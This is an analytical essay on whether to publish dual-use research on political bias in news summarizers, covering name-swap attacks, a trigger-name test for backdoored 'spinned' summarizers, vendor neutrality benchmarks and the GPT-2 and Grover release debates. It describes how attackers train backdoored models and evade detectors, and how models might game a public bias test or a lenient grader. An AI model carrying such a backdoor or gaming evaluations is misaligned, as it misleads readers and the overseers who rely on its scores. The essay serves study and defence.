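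Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. If *k* and *f* are the same as for the browser but only 5 percent of buildings replace their locks, the result is 0.03. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible.

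### A software flaw or a social weakness?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which, like locks, are harder to fix than a browser. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can update. Warning the public about machine-written text has a similar problem, because people may also come to distrust true information.

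A biased summarizer shares features of both. The bias is a defect in a program, and Shevlane and Dafoe say that the main remedy for unintended harms of this kind is to fix the technology. A company that runs a browser's summarizer can change the model once for every user. The same correction would defeat swap-and-restore, because its strength depends on how strong the bias is.

The comparison with a software patch is still imperfect. An attacker can keep an old copy of a model such as BART and never update it. A correction for slant is also harder to test than a patch, because there is generally no neutral summary to check it against.

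A better default also doesn't prevent anyone from asking for slant. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models summarize transcripts and scored the summaries for political neutrality from 1 to 5. Prompts written to induce bias lowered the average score from 4.24 to 2.14, and a large Llama model was about as susceptible as a small one. Developers can therefore correct accidental slant more easily than they can stop a propagandist. The habit of trusting a summary without opening the article is a social weakness that would remain even if every summarizer were fair.

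### Using names to detect a spinned model

The idea behind the name-swap test is also a defense. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who trained spinned summarizers to change their tone when a chosen name appears, proposed a way to catch such models. A spinned model has to write something different when its trigger name is present. Adding that name to an article should therefore change the summary more than adding other names does. The test works as follows:

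1. Collect a set of test articles and a list of candidate names.
2. Insert one of the names into each article, and summarize the article with and without it.
3. Convert each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the two vectors.
4. Average the distances over all the articles to get one figure for the name.
5. Repeat this for every name, and flag any name with an unusually high figure.

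The last step uses an anomaly index,

(*x* − *M*) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where *x* is the average distance for one name, *M* is the median of these averages across all the names, and MAD is the median of their absolute differences from *M*. The test flags a name whose index is above 2.24. Suppose that five names have average distances of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.60. The median is 0.22 and the MAD is 0.01, so the last name has an index of about 25.6 and the fourth only 0.67. An ordinary average would be less useful, because the extreme name would pull it upward and make itself look more normal.

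Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on three models with different kinds of spin, all triggered by the word "Twitter". They used the names of 40 large American companies as candidate triggers. The test correctly identified the trigger and the tampering. It also gave a high index to "Facebook", probably because the models represent the two words similarly.

An outsider can run the test on a commercial service because it does not require seeing inside the model or knowing what slant to look for. An attacker can try to evade the test by training the model to write similar summaries with and without the name, but this also weakens the spin, which gives the test an advantage over many detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can often train a system to avoid detection. They mention the fake-news generator Grover, whose remaining articles were harder to detect after a detector had filtered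 its output.

The main limitation is that the defender has to guess which names to test. A model spinned for a city council candidate will pass the test if nobody puts that candidate on the list. Long lists take a lot of computation because each name requires a new summary of every test article. With 1,000 articles, checking all 535 members of Congress would take 536,000 summaries, including those of the original articles.

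The test can also flag a name when no one has tampered with the model. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about 1.25 percent of names will exceed the threshold by chance, or one name in every two tests of 40 names. Zhou and Tan's results suggest that false alarms can also arise because ordinary summarizers respond to famous politicians based on what they have learned about them. The test cannot detect swap-and-restore, because that attack leaves the model unaltered.

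One way to reduce false alarms is to measure how inconsistent a model is in general. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies swapping to countries by giving models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. It scores how unevenly the models respond and compares the scores with those for control pairs. All seven models responded more unevenly to the main pairs than to the controls. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 4.96 on the main pairs and about 2.85 on the controls. Without the controls, a reader might have attributed the whole 4.96 to political bias.

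Shevlane and Dafoe tell authors to disregard other publications when they assess what attackers gain. It would be inconsistent to count those publications when assessing what defenders gain. So an assessment of how much Zhou and Tan's defense helps defenders should disregard Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, which appeared two years earlier and may already have given defenders the idea.

### Why finding a bias does not fix it

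The chance of finding an effective fix, *f*, is much less certain for political bias than for a software flaw. The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested four kinds of corrective instruction on three of their 13 models, a medium-sized one from each family (Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). One told the model how to be fair, one asked it to act as a fair summarizer, one gave step-by-step guidelines, and one supplied the publishers' political leanings.

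| Measure | What it assesses | Effect of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralization | Share of sentences with a neutral tone | Often large, but dependent on the model and instruction |
| Equal fairness | Gap between the most and least represented political sides | Often large, but dependent on the model and instruction |
| Ratio fairness | Whether the summary keeps the political balance of its sources | Often large, but dependent on the model and instruction |
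| Entity coverage | Share of the people, organizations and places in the articles that the summary names | Worse in all three families |
| Entity sentiment similarity | Whether the summary keeps the articles' tone toward the two most prominent names | Very little |

The step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvements. But attempts to make the summaries fairer also led them to name fewer of the people and organizations in the news, so correcting one bias can introduce another.

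Huang and colleagues also had the largest model in each family compare the family's summaries in pairs and pick the fairest. This improved equal fairness for Llama and left its other measures about the same. For Gemma, it improved ratio fairness but made most other measures worse. It made little difference for Qwen.

No correction worked on sentiment toward named people and organizations, the measure closest to the bias that worries Zhou and Tan. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of change needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose 60 percent of the articles' sentences about a governor are negative and 40 percent neutral, while the summary's are 30 percent negative and 70 percent neutral. If negative and neutral are one step apart, matching the two distributions means moving 30 percent of the sentences one step, so the distance is 0.3.

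Huang and colleagues suspect that instructions mainly affect the surface of the text, while a model's attitude toward a name is part of its internal representations. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also used a sentiment classifier that makes a fair number of mistakes, which could have hidden small improvements.

None of these remedies changed the model itself, and retraining may work better. Phan and colleagues' training, described earlier, roughly tripled a model's score for treating matched political topics evenly, although they did not measure the tone of news summaries toward named people. *AdvSumm* (2025) proposes adversarial training for summarizers, which disturbs the model during training to make it less sensitive to irrelevant details. One of its two test collections contains articles in which earlier researchers had changed people's names to suggest different nationalities.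 Name-swapping research that offers no repair can therefore still help later researchers test theirs.

### What developers have done

The companies that make chatbots now measure political bias themselves. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults, including giving personal opinions, covering one side more than the other and declining to answer without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions affected objectivity the most.

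OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias. This is less reassuring than it seems because the figure covers all answers, and few questions are politically slanted. The test also excludes web search, the feature most similar to summarizing the news.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. As in the name-swap test, the two requests in a pair set the same task on the same topic, but from opposing political perspectives. A model scores well if its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

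Neither announcement mentions Zhou and Tan's study or describes a test of news summaries. Anthropic says it has trained its models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024. Developers evidently had their own reasons to look for political bias, so *k* is probably high for them. It would be hard to attribute their efforts to the name-swap paper.

Publishing a test can still help people outside the company that made it. OpenAI published only sample questions, but Anthropic released its full set of requests and the instructions for grading the answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) used Anthropic's grading method to show that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the request. The original test could not have found this because it focused on American politics and did not compare languages.

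### Training to the test

Developers can also train models to score well on a public test. A model could memorize the questions or learn which answers the grader rates highly, and so score well while remaining slanted in other situations. Developers have a motive to score well. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI", and the executive order of July 2025 made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies.

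Claude's scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports 99 percent for three newer models. Whatever the reason for the rise, the test can show little further improvement once models score 99 percent.

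OpenAI says it designed its evaluation to "test and train" its models, and Anthropic rewards Claude during training for balanced answers. People who complain about political bias want developers to train it out, and developers can use a good test to check whether they have succeeded. Such training can be called cheating only if the improvement is confined to the test.

One way to check whether a model has only learned the published test is to give it new questions of the same kind. If it scores 99 percent on the public questions and 97 on the new ones, it has probably learned to be even-handed, but if it scores 80 on the new ones, it has probably just learned the test. The Stochastic Parrot wrote 36 new pairs and had two models from other companies grade the answers. The graders rated two of the newer Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is some evidence against a large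 gap between public and new questions, but with so few pairs the true rate could be as low as 82 percent, and the test differed from Anthropic's in other ways.

Graders introduce a separate problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the original results, including its own. Anthropic checked some of them with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. A model trained to satisfy such a grader could learn to evade requests politely.

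*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) had a similar problem. It trained models to be even-handed and scored them on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, using one Claude model to supply the training examples and another to grade the results. The paper therefore cautions that the grader may have favored a related model's style, and it treats the gains only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

A high score on one test also does not guarantee a good result on another. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on an experiment by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent. Earlier models from the same two companies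 scored 96 and 89 percent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test.

OpenAI replied that the experiment used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary Princeton report by the Algorithms+Elections Project, offers good support for that reply. In the last days before the midterms, 160 Americans put the same political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

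The Princeton researchers instead found a subtler bias that depended on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each participant asked the questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party, apparently because their emphasis changed. The effect is small, but a developer's standard test would miss it if run on accounts with no history.

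### Developers, auditors, newsrooms and readers

A published method is useful to a defender who can both measure a bias and do something about it. Few defenders can do both:

| | Can they measure the bias? | Can they correct it? | Who benefits from the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, before and after release | Yes, if an effective fix exists | Everyone who uses the corrected model |
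| Outside auditors | Yes, if they can submit enough articles | No, but they can put pressure on the developer | Everyone, if the developer responds |
| Newsrooms | Yes, on their own articles | Partly, by editing summaries or changing models | Their own readers |
| Readers | Rarely | Only for themselves | Themselves |

Outside auditors probably gain the most from publication, because they lack the developers' access and staff and have no product to protect. But a single audit soon goes out of date. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that models change frequently and that researchers usually cannot find out later what a chatbot told people last month. They recommend asking the same questions daily or weekly and recording the answers.

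In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) monitored 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 questions. According to the *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, such monitoring has shown that companies change how their models handle sensitive political topics without announcing it. The name-swap test suits monitoring because a program can repeat it on fresh articles. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that continuous monitoring is expensive, so a published method will not be enough if nobody pays to keep using it.

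A newsroom can test a summarizer before adopting it. The number of articles it needs depends on the size of the bias. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at *p* < 0.05, the number is roughly

*N* = (2.8 / δ)²,

where δ is the average difference in standard deviations. A local newspaper could detect a difference of 0.2 with 196 articles about the mayor, each summarized with the mayor's name and with a rival's. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take 19,600 articles, which is unrealistic for the newspaper, but a bias that small would also matter less to its readers. If the newspaper finds a problem, it can try another model or have an editor correct the summaries. Huang and colleagues specifically advise checking a summary's tone toward the people it names after the model has written it, because they found no instruction that reliably fixes it.

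Readers have fewer options. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots. In that study, more users trusted the answers when the models were prompted to be more neutral. Asking for a neutral summary is therefore a reasonable precaution, but a summary that seems neutral may still leave something out. According to the *Topic Primer*, making a model seem unbiased could also make it less truthful.

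A reader could also swap the names in a single article, but would learn little, because a chatbot's summary may change from one run to the next anyway. Reading the original article is a better check, though it takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

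## Ways to publish a method that could be misused

Zhou and Tan released their paper, data and code together, but authors can decide separately who gets each part of a publication and when. Shevlane and Dafoe list these parts as basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Different people benefit from each, so holding one back can hinder defenders more than attackers, or the reverse.

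### Who would gain from each part

For the name-swap test, the gains would be roughly these:

| Part | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of swapping names | All of swap-and-restore | A rough test that anyone can try |
| The results | The names that raise or lower a politician's prominence in each program | Evidence of a problem, and a list of programs to check first |
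| The code | Little, since search-and-replace is enough for one article | A way to test thousands of articles and to check the original study |
| The articles | Little | A fixed collection for comparing summarizers |
| A trained model | Nothing here, because the study used public models | Nothing here, for the same reason |
| A finished tool | Slanted summaries without any technical skill, if the tool restores the name | A quick check for newsrooms, if the tool reports only the bias |

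Shevlane and Dafoe agree that holding back code makes research harder for less capable attackers to apply, but it also makes it harder for less capable defenders. In this case it would hinder defenders almost entirely, because an attacker needs one good summary, while a newspaper needs hundreds or thousands of pairs to measure a bias.

Leaving out the paragraph about misuse would not have hidden much either, because anyone who follows the test's instructions produces the manipulated summary in the process.

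Authors can also tell a system's developer about a flaw before they tell the public, as computer security researchers usually do. Lent and colleagues recommend doing this 60 to 90 days before publication, but none of the 80 language-security papers they examined reported doing so. Early notice matters for software because attackers act quickly. In one industry report that Lent and colleagues cite, attackers exploited more than half of the widely abused flaws within a day of disclosure.

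An early warning would help more with a browser's summarizer, which its company can update, than with a downloaded model such as BART. Lent and colleagues also point out that fixing a flaw in a language model may require expensive retraining rather than changing a line of code. For downloadable models, they suggest at least emailing the makers or posting a notice on the site that hosts the model.

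### GPT-2 in four stages

The best-known attempt to control a release by timing is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, the company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), in November. In May it also published sample text from all four, so that others could train detectors and look for biases.

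The delay gave researchers time to study each version before a more capable one came out. Four outside institutions received early access, each after extensive negotiation. Cornell University studied whether people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output.

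OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this discussion to press coverage of the announcement, which suggests that a public warning can attract the people it warns about. They found minimal evidence of actual misuse. This is weak evidence about governments, because they are hard to observe and several had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models. It also cannot show whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent.

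Before the largest version of GPT-2 came out, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models had built their own. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students published their model partly to show that a delay could not stop a determined attacker, and partly because they thought such models were the best way to detect machine-written text.

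Their success is good evidence that others could copy GPT-2, but the students adapted code that another university had released for a similar model, Grover. That release made OpenAI's caution less effective.

Another student, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did hold back. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to release a copy of the largest model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to Solaiman and colleagues, he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Persuasion can evidently influence people whom a company cannot control, but one person who isn't persuaded can still publish.

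People disagreed about OpenAI's decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers could make sustainable progress only if they considered how people would misuse released models. Others suspected a publicity stunt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) supports staged release but suggests that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

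A staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased material secret. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, at first let people use the model only on its own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model itself leaked 12 days later.

### Grover, a generator that was also a detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington, reached almost the opposite conclusion from OpenAI. The team built a fake-news generator, Grover, to study the threat before anyone used one on a large scale. Grover wrote articles to match a given headline, date and publication. Paid raters judged how trustworthy articles seemed on a three-point scale. Propaganda written by people averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. Raters were asked mainly about style,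 so the difference does not show that the rewritten articles changed more minds.

Zellers and colleagues based their argument for release on a second experiment, in which they trained several programs to distinguish Grover's articles from human ones, using 5,000 of each. A version of Grover was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best alternative. Language models leave statistical traces in their choice of words, and a similar model is well suited to detecting them. The researchers concluded that if generators were kept private, there would be little defense against attackers who built their own.

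That conclusion is too strong, because the detector also needed examples. When it had seen no more than 256 articles by the largest Grover, it did no better than guessing. Adding articles by a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78 percent. This suggests a compromise of releasing a smaller model, which gives defenders much of what they need, and keeping the largest private for longer.

The Grover team at first let anyone download the smaller versions of its model but required researchers to apply for the largest. More than 30 research teams had received it by the time Rowan Zellers wrote *Why We Released Grover* in The Gradient. Zellers gave three reasons for this openness: the model was not yet good enough to do much damage, a serious adversary could train one for about $35,000, and research on defenses required access to the model itself. The team made the largest version public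 several months later.

A detector that anyone can run is also useful to an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the Grover team kept only the fake articles that passed the detector, those articles were harder to catch. Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 articles and the detector recognizes 920. The attacker publishes only the other 80, and a website that uses the same detector will miss all of them. The website can recover only by finding many of the new articles some other way and retraining the detector on them.

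Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Zellers and colleagues write that filtering did not work well for very long texts. But news summaries are short, so someone who filtered slanted summaries through a public bias detector might have more success.

### What became of the fears

Nobody seems to have documented a major propaganda campaign that used GPT-2 or Grover. Within a few years, the models were hardly worth protecting. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone who rented a suitable server could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2. The text collection the students had assembled for their copy of GPT-2 proved useful for reasons that had little to do with propaganda. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people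 were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

The general fear came true, but with later models. DCWeekly, the fake American newspaper described earlier, rewrote articles with GPT-3, which OpenAI never made available for download. CopyCop very likely runs altered copies of Llama, which Meta did make available for download. Keeping a model on a company's servers therefore did not prevent misuse, but it let the company watch for it and ban the people responsible.

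The hope that generators would provide the defense has held up less well. Investigators learned about the recent campaigns more from journalists, the chatbot companies' records and instructions that operators had carelessly left in their articles than from detectors of machine-written text. Such detectors are also less useful to readers now that honest publishers and ordinary browsers use AI to write. The project's page, *Grover* (2019), had warned that Grover was "not a panacea" and might be less accurate in practice.

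### Calculating whether to publish

The considerations so far can be put into one sum:

net benefit = *D* − *U* + *O*,

where *D* is the harm prevented by better defense, *U* is the harm added by uplift, and *O* is the value of everything else that openness brings, minus any unwarranted distrust that it causes. In the earlier notation, *U* is *N* × *h*. The other benefits include scientific progress and the chance for outsiders to check a result. Shevlane and Dafoe leave these out of their own framework, which covers only misuse and protection against it, and they caution that general benefits may justify publishing something that makes misuse a little worse.

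Most of the inputs come from the formulas in the previous sections. *D* is the existing harm multiplied by the chance that publication protects someone, (1 − *k*) × *f* × *s*. *U* is the product of the number of would-be attackers, the chance that publication makes the difference, *a* × (1 − *b*), and the harm each attacker would do. *b* is the chance that an attacker would have had something as good without the publication.

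The table compares a bias test with a ready-made propaganda tool that rewrites the news with a chosen slant and posts it to a network of websites. All the numbers are invented.

| | Bias test | Propaganda tool |
|---|---|---|
| Existing harm from slanted text | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that publication protects someone | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 |
| Harm prevented (*D*) | 30 | 2 |
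| Would-be attackers | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that publication makes the difference | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Harm by each attacker who benefits | 1 | 5 |
| Harm added (*U*) | 9 | 540 |
| Other benefits (*O*) | 10 | 10 |
| Net benefit | 31 | −528 |

The result for the bias test depends most on how many attackers already have an equally good alternative. The table assumes that 95 percent do. Publishing would do more harm than good if fewer than about 78 percent did, or if each attacker who benefited did about four and a half times as much harm as the table assumes. The quality of the defense matters less. If nobody found a fix, *D* would be zero, but the net benefit would still be 1.

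The propaganda tool is much harder to justify, even if the table underestimates how many attackers have an alternative. A chatbot and a short script can already do much of what the tool does, but if 95 percent of attackers had an equally good alternative, the net benefit of publishing it would still be −33. That share would have to reach almost 99 percent for the net benefit to reach zero.

An author can use the same sum to compare ways of publishing. If withholding the bias test's code halves the harm prevented and the other benefits, but reduces the harm added only from 9 to 8, the net benefit falls from 31 to 12. Withholding the code is then the worse choice, even though it seems safer. For a tool that attackers could not easily build themselves, withholding the code could instead increase the net benefit.

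Nobody can measure most of these inputs, so an author who wants to publish can always choose numbers that favor publishing. The calculation is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about. If one thinks propagandists already have better methods and the other does not, they can look for evidence on that point instead of arguing about openness in general.

### The case against restriction

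Secrecy can protect developers as well as the public. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which is necessary for holding them to account. This matters especially for bias tests, because they often examine a company's product. If outside researchers stopped publishing these tests, companies would still measure their models' politics, but the public would have to rely on the results companies chose to release.

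Lent and colleagues add that most people in computer security have rejected secrecy as a defense because it is hard to maintain, makes people feel safer than they are, and prevents other researchers from checking the work. Yet 36 percent of the papers Lent and colleagues examined came without usable code. They accept that withholding code is sometimes right, but want authors to explain why they did it.

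A legal ban would be even harder to defend. Kaffee and colleagues summarize the objections of Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, who studied attempts to forbid research. A country cannot enforce its ban abroad, and international agreements are rare. Legislators struggle to define a fast-moving subject precisely, and nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will be harmful. People may also use such a law to serve narrow interests. Marchant and Pope would rather forbid the misuse of research than the research itself.

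Their last objection is particularly serious here, because a government that could ban research on political bias could suppress findings that embarrassed it or a friendly company. None of this rules out milder restrictions, such as giving a company two months to correct its summarizer or sharing a trained propaganda model only with researchers who study detection. But when sharing is restricted, researchers without the right connections may be refused access.

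### Authors, reviewers, ethics boards or the field

Authors now make most of these decisions. They know the work best, but they also benefit from publishing it, and they will not all choose the same way. In The Gradient, Zellers conceded that checking everyone who applied for Grover took a lot of time and that the team had invented the rules "in a completely unilateral way." He suggested that reviewers could study a smaller model and vote on whether to release the full one.

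*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) examines what happens when reviewers have no ethics rules to apply. Its example is a paper on predicting prison sentences with a program trained on Chinese court records, presented in 2019 at EMNLP, one of the main language-technology conferences. The paper mentioned no ethics review, and the records could identify some defendants. But the conference's instructions covered only matters such as anonymity and originality, so reviewers had no basis for rejecting the paper on ethical grounds.

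In 2020, the same conference began asking authors to discuss any ethical issues their papers raised, and reserved the right to reject papers that handled them badly. Leins and colleagues welcomed this but doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body, had the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try. They suggested requiring only that anyone who releases code or a model with a paper assess its risks in a standard form and explain how to manage any they find.

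Kaffee and colleagues write that ethical impact statements had become mandatory at ACL conferences by 2023. But most of the papers from that year that Karamolegkou and colleagues searched had no recognizable ethics section, so if the statements were mandatory, compliance was loose or the rule had exceptions. Kaffee and colleagues also complained that the main conferences' checklists did not cover dual use, so they proposed their own.

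Reviewers are also at a disadvantage because they often see a paper after its authors have posted it online. Rejecting it then denies the authors a publication but does not withdraw the method. An ethics board could intervene earlier. Kaffee and colleagues describe a plan for an Ethics and Society Review, which, unlike most existing boards, would consider a project's effects on society when researchers submit their proposal. In a trial, the review influenced the researchers' plans. The review would probably have come too early to catch swap-and-restore.

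Governments also sometimes decide whether researchers can publish a method. Leins and colleagues recall the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who found a way to make bird flu spread between ferrets. The Dutch government required him to obtain an export license before he could publish, and later granted it. Requiring a license can be justified for research on a pathogen that might kill many people, but a slightly slanted summary does too little harm to justify it.

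The field as a whole can still set expectations, even where nobody can enforce them. Shevlane and Dafoe advise choosing a rule for the whole field, which is a reason to avoid both extremes. Banning publication of any bias test that someone could reverse would rule out most of them, and a rule of publishing everything would include trained propaganda models.

A more sensible rule would be to publish tests with their code, warn a company first if it can fix the problem, and restrict models and tools that make slanted text easy to produce. Under this rule, Zhou and Tan would have published much as they did. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov would have had a harder decision about sharing any spinned models, since the same model could help a researcher test a detector or a propagandist slant news summaries.
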